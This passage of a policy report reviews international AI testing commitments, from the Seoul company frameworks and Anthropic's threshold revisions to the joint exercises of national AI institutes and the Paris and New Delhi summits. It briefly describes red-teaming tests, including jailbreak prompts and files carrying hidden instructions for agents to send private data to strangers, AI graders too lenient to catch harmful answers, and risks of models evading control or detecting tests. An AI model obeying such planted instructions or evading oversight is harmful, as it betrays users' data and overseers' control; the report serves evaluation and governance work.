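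The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the time of that summit. The full text is in AGORA's online collection of AI policies, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would assess a model's risks throughout the model's life and set thresholds at which a severe risk, without enough safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". It would explain how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

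The Seoul promise is much more demanding than the G7 code, which left "unreasonable risks" undefined. The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But they could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people would use the model. One company could use a test score as its threshold and another its own estimate of likely deaths, without either breaking the promise.

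The text leaves companies other ways to avoid its commitments. They may withhold commercially sensitive information, and they need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risk. Because the science is changing, the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may evolve, as long as the company publishes its reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Read literally, the text therefore allows a company to drop even that promise if it publicly explains why.

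*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments but noted that they did not settle the crucial parts of any such policy, namely where the thresholds should lie and whether the safeguards would be sufficient. It also warned that a company might publish a basically meaningless policy without anyone noticing.

### The UK institute and its testing record

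At the Bletchley summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Britain had therefore assigned testing to a specific body, stage two on this report's scale, before the summit ended.

In May 2024 the institute released its testing tool, Inspect, as open-source software, which anyone may use and alter. An evaluator gives Inspect a dataset of test items, a "solver" that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. In the invented example from the opening section, the dataset would be the 200 flawed programs, and the scorer would compare the line the model picked with the line experts had confirmed. The evaluator would set the number of attempts to three. A second laboratory with the same files could repeat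 the test without writing its own software.

Inspect directly meets the call at Bletchley for "tools for safety testing". It does much less to provide the "evaluation metrics" mentioned in the same clause, because each evaluator still chooses the test items and decides whether to report the share solved in at least one attempt or in every attempt. Two institutes could therefore both use Inspect and produce figures that aren't comparable.

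The AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. By then it had evaluated more than 30 systems, and it does not appear to have published a newer total. The report covers cyber security, chemistry and biology, among other fields. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In some areas performance was doubling every eight months.

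The institute also examined the safeguards that developers build into their models. The safeguards were improving, but every system it tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* for October 2026 lists a study on whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to the original tools may not help much.

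This is solid evidence of stage four, the use of methods in real tests, and it is more than the G7 process has produced. It is less clear how far Britain has met the Bletchley goal of testing before release, because a count of systems does not show when the institute got access to them. The Bletchley statement gave the institute no right to demand access, so the institute relied on companies' cooperation, which was patchy in the first months.

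### How measurable the company thresholds are

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety policy, according to METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, while Magic and NVIDIA had joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had published nothing suitable, including Mistral, Inflection and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

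METR compared 12 policies in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All except the Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA policies contained capability thresholds. In August 2024, when there were fewer policies to study, METR had found such thresholds in all of them.

Fewer companies promised to halt than the Seoul text would suggest. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that effort, a model might appear to be below a threshold only because the test missed some of its abilities.

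Most companies described their thresholds in words, though METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft chose "qualitative capability thresholds" because it wanted flexibility while the science was at an early stage. Companies defined their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in similar ways, with some differences.

| Company and level | Whom the model would help | Help that counts | Compared with |
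|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" them make and use a weapon | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
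| Microsoft, High | People of medium skill, or experts seeking a novel weapon | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |

An evaluator can test these, but has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose that in a trial 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary internet access and 16% complete it with the model's help. That is an increase of six percentage points, or 60%. One company could call that meaningful and another could disagree, and neither could be proved wrong from its policy. The policies therefore only partly meet the Seoul condition that outsiders should be able to assess a breach.

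Companies have kept revising the policies. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was on its second version and Google DeepMind on its third, which covered models that manipulate people or act against their developers' intentions. Legislators have also taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers of risk. (Later sections cover both.) Part of the Seoul promise has therefore reached stage five in some places, but companies still set the thresholds.

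### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Under it, a model that reached a given level of capability would require stricter safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but moves stronger security against theft by hostile states to the recommendations. It also adds public risk reports every three to six months and a safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

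The change was partly due to the difficulty of measuring risk. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that an uncertain result persuaded few people.

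The company's other main argument was that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had been slow to impose rules on everyone.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change had made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, unlike a report of high risk. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy contained an exception for cases in which a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. A strict threshold also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. On balance,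 they preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

Others dispute how conditional the old promise was. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on other companies, and called the change massive. The Seoul text probably allowed the change, because Anthropic published its reasons. That counts against the text, since a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping.

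### A threshold in use

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, a model would have reached the lower of two levels if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

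Anthropic changed the definition again within months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. The doubling is measured against both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

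Progress has doubled if one year brings the gain that normally takes two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Because yearly gains multiply, two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means a gain of about 81 in a single year, not 18.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the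 researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

Both descriptions of the number are true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public report could not have known how close it was to 2, and the underlying data are too uncertain for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2 with confidence.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Allowing this is reasonable because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already done. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

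Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, and reports with outside review. At the end of November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so this pause was voluntary, and the company can presumably end it at its own discretion.

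### Who should set the thresholds and judge them

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds, test their own models and announce the result. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". One goal in the roadmap, for example, was to develop an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match or beat everything participants in its bug bounties had found. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from the bounties, and completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic may well have met the goal, but it also set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

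Defenders of the Seoul approach can reply that a fixed common threshold would have been premature in 2024. Anthropic's trouble with biology tests supports this argument. If ministers had chosen a score on a biology test as the limit, the leading models would probably have passed it by 2026 without anyone knowing whether they were dangerous. Governments would then have had to stop the models on weak evidence or raise the limit, which would have made later limits less credible. Anthropic still says in version 3.4 that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

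The reply is a valid objection to a fixed score, but not to a common definition. By 2025 several companies were already describing much the same danger, a model that helps people with modest training make a known weapon. Governments could have agreed on one description of that danger and one baseline for comparison while leaving the choice of tests open, which is roughly what the ministers planned at Seoul.

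The reply also doesn't explain why a company should judge its own results. An outside evaluator can apply a rough threshold as well as a precise one, and independence arguably matters more when the threshold is rough, because a rough threshold leaves more room for wishful thinking. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside judgement is feasible, but a company can still limit what the public learns from it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

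Anthropic now accepts much of the objection. In version 3.4 it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators based inside companies. The governments at Bletchley had accepted a role in outside testing three years earlier, but without a law they could test only as far as the companies let them.

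## The network of national institutes: joint tests and a shared method

Leaders at the Seoul summit had hoped for a network of AI institutes, and officials launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run three joint testing exercises, the first just before the launch, and in July 2026 they published a guide to one common kind of evaluation. The exercises showed that competent teams can easily get different scores from the same model, and that an AI grader can miss many harmful answers. The guide is voluntary. Following it would prevent many of these mistakes, but it does not cover most of the tests that matter for severe risks.

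### Ten members and a cautious mission statement

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership has not changed. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text but take part only through the EU, while Kenya is a newcomer. China, which signed at Bletchley, is not a member.

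The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, set out four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. On testing, the members planned to "work towards building common best practices". This work "may include" joint exercises and sharing national results "as appropriate". They also planned shared approaches to interpreting test results "where appropriate".

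In a separate joint statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes committed to building a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Almost any developer could claim the first five, but reproducibility is easier to check because a second team can repeat the test. Three of the institutes had just tried this.

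The United States became the network's first chair. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fake images, but not for joint testing.

### The pilot: one model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Their technical staff met every week and used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot to compare the two tools. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but this didn't matter much because they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than Llama.

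The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores in *A Pilot Testing Exercise*:

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. Two used the same eight examples. The first results still differed by more than five percentage points, so the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could be. After they fixed the code, the scores were within about two points of each other.

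On the reading test, which includes questions that the text does not answer, the American F1 score was more than nine points higher than the British one. F1 combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions, though Singapore added four solved examples. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Both scores are sound, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what an expert could get from the model.

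The American institute also ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the solved examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### When two scores really differ

A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, using the formula in the opening section. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points.

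Suppose two institutes each draw their own 100 questions, and one reports 70% and the other 78%. The margin on the difference has to include the uncertainty in both scores, so it is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 12 points. The gap is 8 points, so the institutes have not shown a difference. If each had used 1,000 questions, the margin would be just under 4 points, and the same gap would be good evidence that the two tests differed in some way.

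The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 100 questions, as they would with a public benchmark, because they can then count the questions on which their results disagree. If the model gained eight correct answers in the second test and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 12, the scores would again be 70% and 78%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Institutes that publish only an average make comparison much harder, because only the question-by-question results distinguish these cases.

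A margin of error also covers only random variation from sampling. The British and American margins on the mathematics test were around half a point, while the fault in Singapore's settings had moved its score by more than six points. A larger sample would have narrowed the margin without correcting that error.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether models behave as safely in other languages as they do in English. The members chose two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The first results appeared on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened.

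*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts into the other nine languages, though they translated only part of the set into a few of them. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, and a third AI model graded the answers as acceptable or not. Staff at each institute checked the answers in the languages they knew, and their verdict overrode the AI grader's.

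On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English. Both, however, protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. Attempts to trick the models produced unacceptable answers more often than any other kind of test. In Japan's own tests, these tricks worked against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

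The AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Japan's institute published a breakdown of 400 answers from one model. Human graders found 81 of these unacceptable, but the AI grader caught only 41 of them. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone would have reported that about 10% of the answers were unacceptable, when the human figure was 20%. With the second model, the AI grader caught 11 of the 30 unacceptable answers. It usually missed the others because the model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

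The human graders also disagreed with each other:

- One prompt asked how a rogue agent would disable copyright enforcement. The model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer too vague to be useful, while the French grader thought it gave usable instructions.
- Some answers repeated a password that the model should have protected. The grader of the Chinese answers counted this as a successful attack, and the English grader did not.
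- A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright there had expired in 2016.
- Korean reviewers sometimes changed their own minds when they read an answer again.

These cases were not the main cause of the differences between languages. More than 80% of the mismatches with English arose because the model had written something different. But human graders could see the AI grader's verdict while they worked, which may have biased them towards it. Japan's institute recommended hiding the verdict in future. Most results also came from a single run.

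Britain also ran a cyber security strand on Mistral Large, using two benchmarks, Cybench and one that France had built. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts before they started, which made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network warned against treating any of the results as a sign that a model was safe to release.

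### Testing agents

The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools and take many steps to finish a task. The Network published its first findings in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the cyber team used a version of Cybench that the US institute, CAISI, had prepared.

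Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to avoid real-world harm. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group required ordinary care; for example, the user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

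People graded everything the agents did, and two AI models graded it separately. The better agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. The AI graders did worse than in the second exercise. They disagreed with the people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, for instance when an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

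The pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not make the tools work, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed for one of these reasons. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and concluded that they were probably worse at following instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. France's institute advised reporting each type of task separately, since one overall pass rate is "extremely difficult to interpret".

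Even the English baseline differs between chapters. The better agent's overall pass rate is 60% in the French chapter and 57% in the Canadian one. The two teams may have treated ungradable tasks differently, but the report doesn't explain the gap.

The second strand tested hacking skills. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and then varied one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also describes the AI Office's contribution.

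The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Under the standard prompt, the two models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% and 8.2% on Cybench. Neither longer instructions nor doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) helped. One model often got stuck in loops until it ran out of tokens, while the other tended to stop early. About half of the Intercode tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a metric that counts a task as solved after one success in ten would have given much higher scores.

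Evaluators' mistakes caused some of the failures. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. More capable models could probably have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may still be too low. The write-up is also inconsistent. The detailed results show that Model E got worse when the evaluators raised the randomness of its output, but the summary of key findings names Model F.

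Since then, two members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), have jointly evaluated how agents leak data during routine use, when nobody is attacking them. They chose such cases because the third exercise had shown that agents and graders both struggle with them.

### A new name and a list of agreed principles

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator. Its minister for AI spoke mainly about trust, which the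 press release described as vital to the adoption of AI.

The United States gives another reason for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members can evidently cooperate on test methods even when their reasons differ.

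In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and choose whether to test a model at its best or under normal use. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow, and consider other languages and cultures. Few scientists would object to these points, but the joint exercises had shown that even specialists don't always follow them.

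Members and companies had not settled what evaluators should prioritise, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. In 2024 the members had promised a shared basis for assessing risk, but fifteen months later they and the companies still disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm.

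The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the answers that individual institutes have since given to three of the questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for being as open as possible, except about material such as weapons-related test questions and ways around safeguards. France suggested that evaluators with little money should first ask which decision their results could change, and start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

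### The guide of July 2026, step by step

The Network finished its first guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically. It builds on a draft from NIST, known as AI 800-2, and takes the evaluator through these steps:

1. Set the objective. The evaluator decides why the test is needed, for example to compare two models or to judge whether one could help hackers.
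2. Define what the test measures. "Skill at hacking" is too broad. "Finding a known flaw in a short program" is precise enough to test, and it limits what the evaluator can claim afterwards.
3. Choose benchmarks. The evaluator reads some of the questions and checks whether they fit the definition, whether they are too easy for leading models, and whether a developer may have trained on them.
4. Design the protocol, which covers the prompts, the settings and the scoring.
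5. Draw out the model's ability. The evaluator tries different prompts and settings until the model performs at the level that the objective calls for, and records every change.
6. Run the test. The evaluator starts with small trial runs, keeps full logs, and notes the exact version of the model and the code.
7. Debug. The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, and looks for cheating, for signs that the model knows it is being tested, and for technical faults that make a model perform below its normal level.

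Many of these steps correspond to problems in the exercises. One step in the guide is to check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, which would have exposed the problem in Japanese. The three institutes were able to find the fault in the pilot because they had full logs.

Under the guide, evaluators should always score different models in the same way so that results are comparable, but they may vary the prompts if they want to measure each model's best performance. This is reasonable, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. But two institutes could both follow the guide and still publish scores as far apart as the British and American ones on the reading test, though readers would at least be able to find out why.

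An evaluator who tries 50 prompts to draw out a model's ability and reports the best score will exaggerate what the model can do, because some of those prompts will have done well by luck. The guide recommends adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and calculating the final score only from the rest. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the evaluator keeps 250 for the final score, the margin of error on a score of 70% grows from about 3 points to about 6. With 25 questions kept from a benchmark of 100, the margin is about 18 points, which is too wide for most purposes. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune prompts on questions from another source.

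### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers neither the design of new tests nor the following kinds of work.

| Left out | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Agent evaluations | What a model can do with tools over many steps |
| Red-teaming | Whether attackers can get past the safeguards |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its users |
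| Human uplift studies | How much better people do at a task with the model than without it |
| Expert assessment | Whether the model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Open-world evaluations, an emerging field | How models perform outside fixed sets of test tasks |
| Interpretation of results | What a score means for a decision |

The guide leaves a large gap in testing for the two kinds of severe risk that ministers named at Seoul: models that help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human control. An automated test can show that a model answers biology questions well, but evaluators need an uplift study to find out whether those answers would bring a novice any closer to a weapon, and red-teaming to find out whether the safeguards would stop the model from helping. To judge whether a model might evade control, they need to know what it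 can do as an agent and what it tends to do when nobody is watching, and the guide covers neither.

Automated tests are still useful for ruling out danger. If a model fails basic questions about viruses even after evaluators try hard to draw out its ability, it is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist. But the tests cannot rule out danger once models pass them. As the previous section described, Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests by early 2026, and the results no longer showed whether the risk was high or low. For the most capable models, the guide therefore covers a first screening but little of the evidence needed for a decision about severe risk.

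Starting with the simplest kind of test is defensible, since new evaluators will probably start there too. The guide refers readers to other organisations for some of what it omits, including METR for agents and the research organisation RAND for uplift studies, and the Network plans to work on agents next. Leaving out interpretation is harder to excuse, because the members said in their 2024 mission statement that they would seek a shared approach to it.

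### A technical body with no powers

The Network cannot demand a model from a company, require anyone to use its methods, or block a release. In November 2024, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the Network's work might suffer because Britain seemed less inclined to make testing compulsory and the American institute's future was in doubt.

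The Network's lack of power has some advantages. The EU regulates AI by law and the United States mostly relies on voluntary testing, so the two would have struggled to agree on a body that could bind them both, but they could agree to compare methods. The lack of power may also make the institutes more honest about mistakes. Singapore's institute let two others examine its code and then published the wrong score beside the corrected one. It might have been more guarded if a company's permission to sell a model had depended on the score. The Network has also lasted through a change of government in Washington and dropping "safety" from its name, which a body with a more ambitious mandate might not have survived.

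Setting limits on risk is also a political choice, so the Network can reasonably supply the methods and leave the requirements to governments, which answer to voters.

The argument against is that governments can put off the requirements indefinitely while pointing to the Network as evidence of progress. In the joint exercises, the institutes studied testing methods on models that were already available, several of them well behind the best of their time. The British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, but outside the Network's exercises. The guide took 20 months to appear and does not commit the ten governments to using it in their own tests. Developers can choose another method, and members can stop contributing, as the United States apparently did for the third exercise.

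Both arguments have merit, but the second is stronger for the most advanced models, because evaluators need access as well as a reliable method, and a technical body can supply only the method. By publishing a guide, the Network has taken the Seoul promise to stage three on this report's scale, and its exercises are a limited form of stage four. To reach stage five, a member would have to write the method into its own law or contracts. The EU has come closest, since its code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, but it does not require developers to use the Network's guide.

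## The Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 summits: wider support, fewer promises on testing

The third AI summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day the Network published the first results of its multilingual tests. Although the institutes were learning how to test models together, their governments promised less on testing in Paris than at the first two summits. The Paris statement contains no commitment on evaluation or technical standards, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China and 87 other countries. That declaration mentions benchmarks once, in a sentence about a voluntary platform. Thirteen companies made a more specific promise in New Delhi, to improve how they test models in neglected languages and settings.

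### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

The word "standards" appears once, in the phrase "policy standards, in line with international frameworks". The signatories did not explain the phrase, but it presumably refers to principles for governments, which would not help a laboratory test a model. "Audit" also appears once, in a list of activities that a new initiative for public-interest AI would support. Evaluations, benchmarks and capability thresholds do not appear.

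The signatories acknowledged earlier work by the OECD, the EU and the G7, including the Hiroshima process. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", wording that acknowledges those commitments without renewing them. In the same paragraph they promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency.

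The most significant omission from the Paris statement is thresholds for severe risk. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready by the Paris summit, and 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by then. In their statement, the Paris signatories neither presented proposals nor reviewed whether the companies had kept their promise.

During the preparations, a working group set out to map AI governance, from technical standards to public policies. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and they met for seven months, according to the group's Indian and French co-chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Such a map can show governments which standards are missing, though other bodies would still have to write them.

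In *Expert Comment*, a response from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety but thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Downing Street also denied that Britain was following the American lead.

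These reasons are rather vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain may have wanted more on testing, since its own institute tests models for risks to national security. But the government did not say that testing was what the statement lacked, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

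The United States declined to say why it stayed out of the Paris statement, the Law Gazette reported. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance criticized an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to BusinessCloud. The speech is only indirect evidence of the US reasons, because the statement would not have regulated anything.

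### What 92 endorsers agreed to in New Delhi

When India released the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it (Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026)). More countries joined after the summit, bringing the total to 92 by April. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

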